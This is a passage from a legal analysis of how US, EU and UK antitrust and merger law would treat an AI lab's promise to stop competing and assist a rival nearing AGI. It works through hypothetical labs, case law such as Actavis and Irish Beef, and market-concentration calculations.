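The court asked whether, at the time of the agreement, the restraint could have helped the companies' wider cooperation succeed. According to the decision, which Felstead quotes, the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". A year later, in *Rothery Storage & Van v. Atlas Van Lines*, another appeals court upheld a moving company's policy against agents who competed with it while using its name and equipment. It held that an ancillary restraint must be subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and make that transaction more effective. Any part of a restraint that goes further than the transaction needs is not protected.

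Suppose Labs A and B set up a joint programme to learn how to control Lab A's most capable model. Lab B's researchers would need to see how Lab A trained the model, and test results that Lab A has shown to nobody else. Lab A would be foolish to share these with a company that could use them to build a competing model the following month. If Lab B suspended its own training while its researchers had access, Lab A could share much more. This is a serious argument, similar to the appliance retailer's worry about its neighbour.

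It still faces two objections. Lab A could protect its secrets with less drastic measures, such as confidentiality agreements and a rule that keeps the visiting researchers off Lab B's own models for a year. Felstead describes how OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025, and neither had to leave the market. But they did not exchange the kind of secrets that a joint programme on an unreleased model would require.

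Lab B's own promise also undermines the claim that the halt is subordinate. The Assist Clause puts "stop competing" first, and a halt eases racing pressure even if the labs never do any research together. Even if Lab B drafts the agreement carefully, a plaintiff would quote the promise it published years ago to argue that Labs A and B wanted the halt first and added the research for legal cover.

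The labs could go further and put their frontier work into a jointly owned company. Texaco and Shell combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States in a joint venture called Equilon, which charged the same price for both brands. Station owners called this price fixing, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006). Texaco and Shell had pooled their capital and shared the profits and risks, so Equilon was a single company setting the prices of its own products. By the same reasoning, a joint AI company could decide to train one model instead of two.

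However, the station owners had not challenged the creation of Equilon, which federal and state authorities had already reviewed. A joint AI company would still have to withstand any legal challenge to its formation, much as a full merger would.

### New conduct and the rule of reason

Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to conduct they have not seen before. When the Supreme Court considered the NCAA's limits on televised college football in 1984, the U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief against automatic condemnation, partly because courts had little experience with such arrangements. It also pointed out that the colleges had a legitimate cooperative relationship, since they could not stage games without agreeing on some rules.

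Lab B could argue that its contract is new to the courts, since none has ever judged an agreement to stop building AGI. But the plaintiff would describe the contract as one competitor's agreement to leave the field to another, which courts have judged many times. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to suspend the per se rule for doctors' maximum fees merely because judges had little antitrust experience with health care. Lab B therefore has to show that the arrangement itself is new, which is harder than showing that the industry is new. Labs can also build AI systems without limiting one another's output, unlike football teams, which need common rules to run a league.

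Even if Lab B persuades a court to use the rule of reason, it may still lose. The NCAA avoided the per se rule in 1984, but the Supreme Court still struck down its television plan and repeated that defendants may not argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

Courts applying the rule of reason usually follow three steps. The plaintiff must first prove a substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a justification, and if they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would achieve the same benefit, as the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) explains in an analysis of *Alston*. Some courts finally weigh the harms against the benefits.

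A customer suing Labs A and B would first argue that their agreement removed a competitor. The seriousness of that loss depends on facts that a published promise cannot establish, such as how many customers regard Labs A and B as their first two choices and how quickly Labs C, D and E could replace Lab B's work. The plaintiff would not have needed to prove these facts under the per se rule, but doing so under the rule of reason could take years and require a great deal of expert evidence.

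Lab B would then have to present the agreement's benefits in terms of competition. It could argue that the joint programme will bring a better model to market sooner, or a more reliable one that customers will pay more for. It could not count the slower race as a benefit, even by defining its product as AGI built without a race. The NCAA made a similar argument in *Alston* when it treated limits on athletes' pay as part of what made college sport distinctive. The Supreme Court rejected it because a business cannot protect a restraint by relabelling it as a feature of the product.

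The third step is probably where the labs are most vulnerable, because the plaintiff could propose the same research programme with Lab B still in business. *Alston* gives them some help. The law firm Constantine Cannon, in *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, notes that the Court rejected a test requiring defendants to use the least restrictive means available and warned judges against mistakenly condemning legitimate business arrangements. The NCAA lost because the trial judge had found its rules "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". A promise never to build AGI would probably draw the same criticism, though a six-month pause tied to access to Lab A's secrets might avoid it.

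### Paid withdrawal

Now suppose Lab A pays Lab B $10 billion to stop training models. The Supreme Court considered payments to stay out of a market in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay held a patent on a testosterone gel, and Actavis wanted to sell a cheaper generic version. Solvay sued for infringement, but when they settled, Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. Actavis agreed to keep its version off the market until 2015, about five years before the patent expired. The companies said the money was for services, including promoting Solvay's gel to doctors. The FTC said these services were worth little.

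Such a payment keeps the patent holder's prices high and splits the gain between the two companies at consumers' expense, according to Justia's summary of *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Actavis, Inc* (2013). A large payment with no good explanation suggests that the patent holder doubted its patent and was buying off a competitor. But the U.S. Supreme Court refused to presume such settlements unlawful and told courts to use the rule of reason. The payment may have an innocent explanation, such as litigation costs the patent holder saved or services it received, according to the law firm Robins Kaplan.

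This is unlikely to help Lab B much. A valid patent gives its owner the right to exclude competitors, so Solvay may have been entitled to keep Actavis out without paying anything. Lab A has no right to stop Lab B from building AGI, so the $10 billion looks like the price of Lab B's departure, and the case looks more like *Palmer*. A court would very likely apply the per se rule.

Dropping the cash payment would offer limited legal protection. Lab A could pay with shares, discounted computing power or a portion of its future profits from AGI, and a court would look at the value that changed hands. Even an unpaid agreement to stop is an agreement between competitors to reduce output. Lab B's stockholders will also want to know what the company gets for giving up its most valuable project. The more Lab A offers, the easier it is for a plaintiff to argue that the labs shared the profits of reduced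 competition.

### Withdrawal with staff and weights

Lab B might instead transfer its research team and model weights to Lab A, and promise not to compete with what it has transferred. This is much closer to the sale of a business, where the law has long accepted a seller's reasonable promise not to compete. A buyer would pay less for a shop if the seller could open another across the street. The promise must cover no more, and last no longer, than the buyer needs.

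The outcome would depend largely on what Lab A did with its new resources. If it combined the two teams and trained a model that neither could have built alone, the labs could show the integration that *Polk Bros.* requires. If it put the weights in storage and gave the researchers no work, the transfer would look like a pretext. A court would examine the plans the labs made when they signed, so vague hopes of working together would not be enough.

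Lab B may not need to promise not to compete. If most of its research team has left, it cannot train a frontier model for some time, whatever the contract says. The promise would mainly prevent Lab B from hiring a new team and trying again, which a competition authority would want it to be free to do. The safest version of the agreement would transfer the people and the weights, protect Lab A's confidential information, and leave Lab B legally free to return.

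A careful transfer of this kind has a reasonable chance of escaping the per se rule, but it could still be challenged under the rule of reason. Lab A would absorb the best assets of one of its four main rivals, and a plaintiff could argue that a non-exclusive licence would have been enough. The transfer could also need clearance as an acquisition. If it gave Lab A a monopoly, plaintiffs could add a claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and conspiracies to monopolise.

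### Safety help while Lab B stays in business

The least risky agreement leaves Lab B free to train and sell models while it helps Lab A with safety. Lab B could test Lab A's unreleased models for dangerous behaviour, lend it computing power for safety experiments, or share a method for detecting deception. Neither lab would promise to limit its output or its pace. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle at its first step, proving harm to competition. Some joint research also has statutory protection.

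The labs would still need to control what they tell each other. A safety tester may need to know what a model can do, but rarely needs to know its launch date or price. Felstead also warns against informal specialisation, in which two labs tacitly agree to stay out of each other's sectors. If Lab B gradually gave up capabilities work because Lab A expected it to become the safety partner, a plaintiff could argue that the labs had divided the market without a written agreement.

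This version keeps only half of the promise, because Lab B assists Lab A but continues to compete. That could still help if Lab A is short of safety expertise, but it does little if Lab A is cutting its tests short because Lab B is about to overtake it. The legal risk rises the more Lab B agrees to stop competing, which is the part of the promise meant to ease the race, and better drafting can only partly reduce that risk.

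### Who could sue, and for how much

Several kinds of plaintiff could challenge the agreement. The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under the Sherman Act, while the FTC can bring only civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most US antitrust cases, according to an FTC statement that Felstead quotes. In *Palmer*, the plaintiffs were people who had paid for the Georgia course.

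Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, plus their lawyers' fees. Suppose the agreement let Lab A overcharge 20 million subscribers by $5 a month for a year. The subscribers would lose $1.2 billion and could recover $3.6 billion. Each participant in an antitrust conspiracy is generally liable for the whole sum, and a company that pays it has no right under federal law to recover a share from the others. Lab B could therefore owe billions for prices that Lab A charged after Lab B had left the market.

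Customers might find it difficult to prove an overcharge, since AI prices fall quickly and they would have to show that prices would have fallen faster without the agreement. Customers who bought through an intermediary usually cannot claim damages under federal law, though many states allow such claims under state law. Labs C, D and E would have trouble suing over higher prices, because they would benefit from them. They would have a better claim if the agreement shut them out of something they needed, such as Lab B's data centres.

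Criminal penalties include fines of up to $100 million for a company, and fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. A court can raise the fine to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear per se offences such as price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, so a secret payment to leave the market would carry the greatest risk of prosecution. They would probably hesitate to charge executives who had announced a safety agreement and taken legal advice, but publicity and good motives are no defence to a per se charge.

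Plaintiffs could seek an injunction under the Clayton Act to block the agreement, but they would need to act quickly. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a private case that followed the carmakers' settlement, the companies argued that a court could only stop the threatened conduct, which the decree had already done. Labs A and B could make a similar argument once the transfer was complete. A judge could cancel Lab B's promise not to compete, but could hardly order its former researchers to return or undo what Lab A had learned from the weights.

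## How would EU and UK competition law treat the promise?

EU competition law will apply to the deal between Labs A and B if it affects customers in the EU, even if both are American companies and sign it in California. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) exempts those that bring consumers enough benefit. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks Article 101 up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

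Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is the fullest published legal analysis of the Assist Clause. Both worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Hua was a practising competition lawyer. They ask whether the published promise could itself breach Article 101(1), and whether carrying it out could be a separate breach. They conclude that a promise one lab makes entirely on its own is lawful, but that two labs may break the law as soon as they reach an understanding about it, even if neither ever stands down.

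### When a public promise becomes a concerted practice

A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Companies engage in one when they "knowingly substitute practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) states that a company may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, but may not contact them, even indirectly, to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. It adds that a declaration of intention can be enough for a concerted practice if it substantially reduces a rival's uncertainty about what the company will do.

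The case concerned fourteen container shipping lines that regularly announced price increases several weeks ahead. One line would go first and others would follow. In autumn 2012, for example, fourteen lines announced increases of $500 to $550 per container unit on routes from the Far East to Europe, all starting on 1 November. The Commission suspected that the lines meant these announcements for one another. Customers learned the size of the increase but not the full price, and they couldn't rely on the increase taking effect, because a line could cancel it if too few rivals followed.

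The lines denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop publishing price increases on their own for three years. If they published prices, they had to give the main components, treat the total as a binding maximum, and publish no more than 31 days before the prices took effect.

The Commission found no evidence of an agreement in the container shipping case, and it closed the case without deciding whether the lines had broken the law. Hua and Belfield therefore overstate the decision when they write that the Commission "has held" that announcements like these can constitute an agreement. The Commission also accepted that a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice, although that may change if competitors respond with their own announcements. Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) calls the Commission's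 case a significant departure from *Woodpulp*, where the EU's Court of Justice declined in 1993 to infer collusion from pulp producers' quarterly price announcements.

Lab B's promise is like a shipping line's first announcement in a round that no other line joined. If Labs C, D and E published matching promises within weeks, the pattern would look more like the shipping lines', though the promises would still contain no prices or dates. The Assist Clause shares one weakness with the shipping announcements. OpenAI can drop it at will, so outsiders cannot plan around it. When Lab B withdraws, it would do well to copy the terms the shipping lines accepted and give customers complete, binding notice at a time when they can use it.

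A private message is riskier in the EU than in the US, where a message alone is not an agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice accepted that a single meeting between competitors could be enough for a concerted practice. EU law also presumes that a company that learns a rival's plans this way and stays in the market takes them into account. If Lab B tells Lab A in confidence that it will stop training in March, Lab A cannot safely keep quiet and should object clearly or report the message to the authorities.

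### Two breaches or one long one

Lab B could carry out its promise alone by slowing its research, putting researchers on leave or moving them to safety work. Hua and Belfield regard this as lawful if it is truly unilateral, but warn that it can stop being unilateral if labs discuss the timing or method. If Lab B instead joins Lab A's project, the labs plainly have an agreement, and its terms must satisfy Article 101.

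The Commission could also treat an early understanding and its later implementation as a "single and continuous infringement". Suppose Labs A and B agree in 2026 that Lab B will stand down when the trigger is met, and Lab B does so in 2029. The Commission would have to show that the labs had an overall plan with a common objective, and that each meant to contribute to it and either knew what the other was doing or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A published promise would make the overall plan unusually easy to prove.

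The fine could then reflect three years of wrongdoing instead of a few months. Each lab could be liable for what the other did during that period, and the five-year time limit for imposing a fine would start only when the infringement ended. Hua and Belfield suggest that labs leave one another free to decide how to carry out their promises, and avoid discussing it. They think avoiding coordination on the objective may be less feasible, since labs may need to know who else has accepted the obligation. But a shared objective is the first thing the Commission would look for, so this advice leaves much of the risk in place.

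### Joint research under the 2023 rules

Hua and Belfield assess Lab B's assistance mainly as a research and development agreement. EU law favours such agreements and gives many of them a block exemption, which makes them lawful without individual review. Hua and Belfield relied on the 2010 exemption, which expired in June 2023. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) replaced it, lasts 12 years and keeps most of the same limits.

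One limit is that competitors may hold no more than 25% of the market between them when they sign. If the five labs had equal shares, Labs A and B would together hold 40%, and a real leader might exceed 25% alone. Lab B could not avoid the limit by withdrawing its products first if it would probably have returned within three years without the agreement. The regulation would still count it as a potential competitor.

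No market-share limit applies when the research would create an entirely new demand. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) give the example of the first vaccine against a virus. But the limit applies when a new product meets the same demand as the one it replaces, as compact discs did when they replaced vinyl records. In 2021 Hua and Belfield could not tell which of these AGI would resemble, so they analysed both. The compact disc now seems the better comparison, since labs sell a series of models that do more and more of the same work. The 25% limit would therefore probably apply to Labs A and B.

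The regulation also generally denies the exemption to agreements that limit output or sales, whatever the parties' market shares. If Lab B promised to take its models off the market, the whole agreement would normally lose the exemption. A promise to halt research may fit within the exemption more easily. The regulation forbids partners to restrict each other's research in unconnected fields, or in the same field after the project ends, but it allows restrictions in the same field during the project. Lab B could therefore suspend its own AGI programme during a joint one. An exception also lets partners agree not to sell competing products while they jointly exploit their results.

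These allowances cover much of what Lab B promised, but they come with conditions. The labs can agree that only Lab A will sell the resulting product, but both must have full access to the final results for further research, so Lab A could not keep them from Lab B's researchers. A lab that wanted a single careful developer to control AGI might find that hard to accept. The labs also have to do real research together. The exemption covers a licence of intellectual property only if the project needs the licence and licensing is not the project's main purpose, so it would not cover a deal in which Lab B handed over its technology and closed.

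The Commission considered a stricter rule for companies that compete in innovation. Its draft required at least three competing research efforts comparable to the partners' own, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*. Labs C, D and E would have just met that requirement, but the Commission dropped it after consultation. The Commission can still withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict competition in innovation, as Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023) explains. Labs A and B could therefore meet every condition and still lose the exemption later.

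An agreement outside the exemption can still be lawful. Hua and Belfield expect competition problems if both labs could have built AGI independently, if they start to cooperate when they are close to launching it, and if the remaining labs are too weak to compete. For existing products, they suggest that a combined market share above roughly 40% to 50% may start to raise concerns. They advise labs to cooperate as early as possible, because cooperation removes little competition while neither lab is near success. This is sound legal advice, but the Assist Clause hardly fits it, because the clause takes effect only when the leader may be two years from AGI.

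### The four conditions and the catch-22

Even if the agreement restricts competition, Labs A and B can rely on Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that the agreement satisfies its four conditions.

The agreement must first improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Hua and Belfield think safer AI could qualify, but the labs would have to show how the agreement produces it. They could show this fairly easily if Lab B had expertise that Lab A lacked. Showing that a slower race makes AI safer would be harder, because competition authorities usually assume that rivalry improves products, including their safety. The labs would need evidence that racing makes these products worse. Hua and Belfield advise them to rely on ordinary cost savings as well, which are easier to measure.

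Lab B would still be in a better position than in the US, where the Supreme Court refused to consider the engineers' argument that competition endangered the public. Lab B could make a similar argument under Article 101(3), but it would have to prove it.

The second condition requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, enough to outweigh what they lose. Suppose the agreement costs each customer an extra €60. If regulators value a life saved at €4 million, the agreement would make up for that by cutting each customer's risk of death by 15 in a million. Anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously would expect a far greater benefit. But the labs would have to support their figure with evidence, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that precisely.

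Every restriction in the agreement must also be indispensable to the benefit. If outside audits or closer monitoring would make AI equally safe, Lab B's withdrawal would fail this condition. The labs would have to explain why Lab B could not help with safety while staying in business.

Finally, the agreement must not let the labs eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. Hua and Belfield call the result a "catch-22", because the more competition remains, the safer the agreement is legally, but the less it slows the race. If only Lab B stands down, Lab A still has three rivals and a strong reason to hurry. If Labs C, D and E also join Lab A, the race ends, but the agreement eliminates the competition that the law requires.

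The rivals' strength matters as well as their number. Lab A gains the most time if its closest rival withdraws, but agreements between the closest rivals raise the most serious concerns under competition law. Weak remaining labs would put little pressure on Lab A, so a regulator might not count them as viable competitors.

Hua and Belfield propose slowing the race substantially while leaving enough competition to satisfy the law. They expect enough competition to remain anyway, because many labs will probably not make the promise. This may work if Labs C, D and E are well behind in the race to AGI but still sell good current models, since they would keep prices down without pressing Lab A to rush. But regulators may assess competition in innovation separately from competition in current products, in which case the labs would have solved only part of the problem.

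They also recommend several practical steps:

- Each lab should decide alone whether to make the promise, and should not urge its rivals to make one.
- A lab that stands down should do so unilaterally if it can.
- If it must cooperate with the leader, it should shift its researchers to a related area such as safety instead of closing its AI development.
- The partners should bring complementary skills, and should document any savings.

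The third step would keep Lab B's research capacity intact, so it could resume building models if Lab A proved careless. But Lab B's safety research would not compete with Lab A's next model, and a regulator would still ask whether Lab B had agreed to stop building its own.

### Irish beef and German cars

Hua and Belfield write more about the effects of joint research than about whether the halt could be a restriction by object, which is an agreement harmful enough by nature that no one has to prove its effects. Two European decisions suggest that a finding of restriction by object is the bigger danger.

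In 2002, Ireland's ten main beef processors formed a company to reduce excess capacity in their industry by 25%. Processors that stayed would pay others to leave, through a levy of €2 for each animal slaughtered, rising to €11 for each animal above their usual volume. Those that left had to close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and stay out of the Irish industry for two. The processors argued that a smaller industry would be more efficient, and a study commissioned by the industry and the government had recommended fewer plants.

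In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), usually called *Irish Beef*, the Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object. An agreement can restrict competition by object even if it also pursues legitimate aims, so it didn't matter whether the processors were trying to rescue an industry in crisis. The Court said the processors could argue efficiency under Article 101(3), but they abandoned the plan in 2011 before the Irish courts had ruled on that argument.

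If Lab A paid Lab B to close its training programme, the arrangement would closely resemble the processors' deal. Lab B could point out that the processors' higher levy also discouraged the remaining companies from expanding, while Lab A would be free to grow. An unpaid withdrawal is a little easier to defend. But the Court objected mainly to companies deciding together what each should decide alone, and Lab B would still be doing that if it negotiated its exit with Lab A. The Court observed that the processors could lawfully have competed harder or merged, though mergers have their own rules.

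In the second decision, in July 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. From 2009 to 2014 the three carmakers agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides, and on how far a car should go between refills. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and by colluding each made sure the others would not compete by using it. The Commission had never treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel.

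Unlike these companies or the American carmakers, Lab B would not be holding back a remedy. That may help under Article 101(3), but it probably would not stop the Commission from finding a restriction by object. The decision is even more relevant to a common ceiling, such as Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, because those companies also stayed in the market and agreed how far to go. But they settled the case, so no court tested the Commission's reasoning.

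The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop software to control its dosing. Labs could probably cooperate similarly on test methods or security standards. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel, so a lab that regretted a secret stand-down agreement would have a strong reason to report its partner.

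### Safety as a public interest

The Court of Justice has sometimes allowed restrictions that serve a public interest without requiring them to meet the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this restricted competition but held that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. Hua and Belfield mention the case as another possible defence but note that the bar's rule had a public-law character that a deal between AI companies would lack.

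*European Superleague* (2023) has since made that defence much weaker. European football's governing bodies had threatened to punish clubs and players that joined a breakaway league. The Court held that a defendant cannot use the *Wouters* reasoning to justify a restriction by object, and must satisfy Article 101(3) instead. If a stand-down agreement resembles *Irish Beef*, Lab B would therefore have to show that its public-interest argument meets all four conditions of that article. *Wouters* may still help an industry body with an open safety code that restricts competition only incidentally.

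The 2023 Guidelines' chapter on sustainability agreements offers a more promising model. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include social development and human rights, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so AI safety might qualify. But the labs would not get a separate set of rules, because sustainability agreements are not a distinct legal category, as another firm, Luther, explains. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional approach while considering broader kinds of benefit.

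*The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* (Czapracka, Harjula and Kuhn, 2023) describes a "soft safe harbour" for common standards that meet six conditions. Among other things, companies must be free to stay out, and those that join must be free to set themselves stricter rules. In addition, either the participants must hold no more than 20% of the market, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. An article published by Conventus Law notes that an agreement to phase out or withdraw unsustainable products can qualify.

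By analogy, all five labs might adopt a standard under which none sells a model that fails a safety test. They could also use an argument the Commission accepts for sustainability, that companies sometimes need to cooperate because whoever acts first would be at a disadvantage. This closely matches the labs' complaint that none of them can slow down alone without losing ground. But a stand-down agreement differs from a safety standard in that Lab B would stop competing because Lab A was ahead, even if Lab B's own models were safe.

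Under the Guidelines, companies may also rely on benefits to society only if the people who gain substantially overlap with the consumers the agreement harms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission’s Revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* adds that consumers in the affected market must receive full compensation. The labs could show an overlap fairly easily, since a catastrophe would harm their customers along with everyone else. But they could not justify a loss to those customers by counting lives saved among people who never use AI.

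### Where UK law differs

The UK's Chapter I prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, is worded much like Article 101(1) and has a similar exemption. The UK also has a block exemption for joint research, again with a 25% limit. General guidance on cooperation from the UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), broadly follows the EU's.

Since Brexit, however, section 60A of the Act has required the CMA and UK courts to avoid inconsistency only with EU case law from before 2021, and it lets them depart even from that in some circumstances. By default, they must therefore still follow *Irish Beef* and *Wouters*, but not the later *European Superleague* ruling. This lets Lab B argue in the UK that a public interest can justify even a restriction by object. A UK court might well follow *European Superleague* anyway, because its reasoning builds on older cases.

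The CMA has gone further than the Commission on climate benefits. Its *Green Agreements Guidance*, published in October 2023, lets companies that cooperate against climate change count the benefits to all UK consumers, even those who never buy the products concerned. The CMA treats climate change differently because of the exceptional threat it poses. For other environmental agreements, companies must still show enough benefit to the consumers affected.

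The guidance covers only environmental agreements, but the size of the threat is a natural argument for the CMA to take the same view of AI catastrophe. Lab B could then count the benefit to everyone in the UK of a slower race, which would make the second condition much easier to satisfy. The labs would still have to prove that Lab B's withdrawal was indispensable and left enough competition. The CMA also offers informal advice on green agreements and says it will not fine companies that discussed their plans with it, disclosed everything relevant and followed its advice, but it has made no such offer for AI safety.

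The CMA has also penalised competitors for agreeing to do less. In 2025 it fined ten carmakers and two trade bodies more than £77 million, partly because they had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required.

Unlike the EU rules, UK law also has criminal penalties for individuals. Executives who agree with a rival to limit supply or production can face up to five years in prison. The offence generally requires both companies to accept limits, so a one-sided withdrawal might fall outside it, unless prosecutors could show that the labs had divided customers between them. The offence also does not apply if the companies arrange to publish the details officially before they carry out the agreement. Doing so would protect Lab B's executives from prison, but Lab B could still be fined.

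## Would joining the leader be a merger that regulators could block?

A merger is the most complete way to keep a stand-down promise, and it seems to be what Amodei meant by "merge and assist". It also avoids the main problem with an agreement between rivals, because Labs A and B cannot conspire with each other once they are one company. Lab A can then close Lab B's training programme as freely as its own. But competition authorities can examine the merger first and ask a court to block it. If Labs A and B are the two largest labs, US regulators will presume that the merger is illegal.

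### What counts as an acquisition

Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions that "may" substantially lessen competition, so the government only has to show that harm is likely. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a merger that fails this test is illegal even if it benefits society in other ways. Lab B's safety argument is therefore about as weak here as it was under the engineers' case.

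Section 7 can apply even if Lab A does not take control of Lab B. Groza and Oudin note in *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships* that US courts read "assets" very broadly, and that one court treated an exclusive licence to distribute a television series as an acquisition. An exclusive licence to Lab B's model weights or the purchase of its data centres could also count.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of large deals. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), this requirement generally applies when the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million of the seller's stock or assets. Below $535.5 million, it also depends on the size of the companies, but a deal between frontier labs would almost certainly be larger than that. After notifying the agencies, the labs must wait 30 days before closing, and much longer if the reviewing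 agency demands more information.

Notifying the agencies of a merger takes less paperwork than it did a year ago. The FTC introduced a far more demanding form in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and companies went back to the old form in March 2026. The waiting period stayed in force throughout. *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the agencies are considering a new rule.

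An agency that objects to a merger has to go to court to stop it. The FTC used to bring many of these cases before its own administrative judge, but it now challenges mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. The states and private parties that could challenge an agreement can also challenge a merger, though private suits against mergers are rare. Labs C, D and E could therefore oppose the deal, and the agencies would certainly ask for their views.

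### The concentration test

The FTC and the Justice Department assess mergers under guidelines they issued in December 2023. The Trump administration kept them, as The Global Legal Post notes. An FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that the guidelines help the agency judge deals in a field as volatile as AI (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). The guidelines do not bind judges, and Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether they would change how courts analyse mergers.

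However, the concentration test in the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* returns to thresholds that the agencies first used in 1982. It relies on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's market share. A market with one company scores 10,000, and a market with five equal companies scores 2,000. The agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market.

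Suppose Lab A has 35% of the market, Lab B 25%, Lab C 20%, and Labs D and E 10% each. The index is 35² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 2,450, so the market is already highly concentrated. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so a merger of Labs A and B would raise it by 2 × 35 × 25 = 1,750.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Lab E | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
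| Today | 35% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2,450 |
| Lab A buys Lab B | 60% | – | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4,200 |
| Lab B closes and its customers spread proportionally | 46.7% | – | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3,244 |

The merger exceeds every threshold by a wide margin. Labs A and B could try to rebut the presumption, but the further a merger exceeds the thresholds, the stronger the evidence the agencies expect.

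If Lab B closes, the index still rises by almost 800 points, to 3,244, but regulators have no merger to review. That figure assumes that Lab B's customers divide among the other labs in proportion to those labs' market shares. If Lab A's models were the closest substitute and all of the customers moved there, the index would reach 4,200, the same as after a merger. In that case, merger law might block an agreement between the labs even though Lab B could cause the same increase in concentration by closing.

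The presumption would also apply if a smaller lab made the pledge. If Lab D joined Lab A, the index would rise by 700. Because Lab A has 35% of the market, absorbing any rival with more than about 1.5% would raise the index by over 100, and a lab smaller than that probably puts little competitive pressure on the leader.

Lab B could not easily avoid the test by selling only part of its business and closing the rest. The guidelines also cover acquisitions that threaten to drive a company out of the market. If Lab B sold Lab A its data centres and could no longer serve its own customers, the agencies could count the loss of Lab B as an effect of the sale.

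### Which market?

All these figures depend on how a court defines the market, and AI markets are hard to define. Lab B might have 25% of paid chatbot subscriptions, 10% of sales to software developers, and a much smaller share if the market includes models that anyone can download and run for free. The government would probably argue for a narrow market in frontier models, and the labs for a broad one. A market in AGI research would be even harder to measure, since nobody sells AGI yet.

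Barnett, a law professor who is sceptical of antitrust action in AI, adds in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) that current market shares may be a poor guide to future ones. Nokia and BlackBerry, Barnett recalls, looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone and Android made them insignificant. But Barnett was mainly defending partnerships between large technology platforms and AI developers, and a merger of two leading developers is harder to defend. If leadership changes quickly, the lab in second place may well be the next leader, and a merger would remove it as a competitor.

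Lab B would also find it awkward to tell a judge that Lab A's lead might soon disappear, when it had just stood down because Lab A was close to AGI.

The government can still lose if the market's boundaries are uncertain. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because it failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly. The judge thought that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market. The FTC appealed in January 2026. A merger case would be easier because the FTC would not need to prove a monopoly. When market shares are hard to measure, the agencies can count significant competitors instead, and a fall from five frontier labs to four is easy to explain to a judge.

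### Why a healthy lab is not a failing firm

Lab B's most natural defence is that it will stop competing whether or not the merger happens, so customers lose nothing from the merger. US law accepts a version of this argument for companies that are about to collapse. Under the US Department of Justice's *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, the merging companies must prove that the seller faces a grave probability of business failure, usually because it will soon be unable to pay its debts. They must also prove that the seller has little or no prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy and that no other buyer is available.

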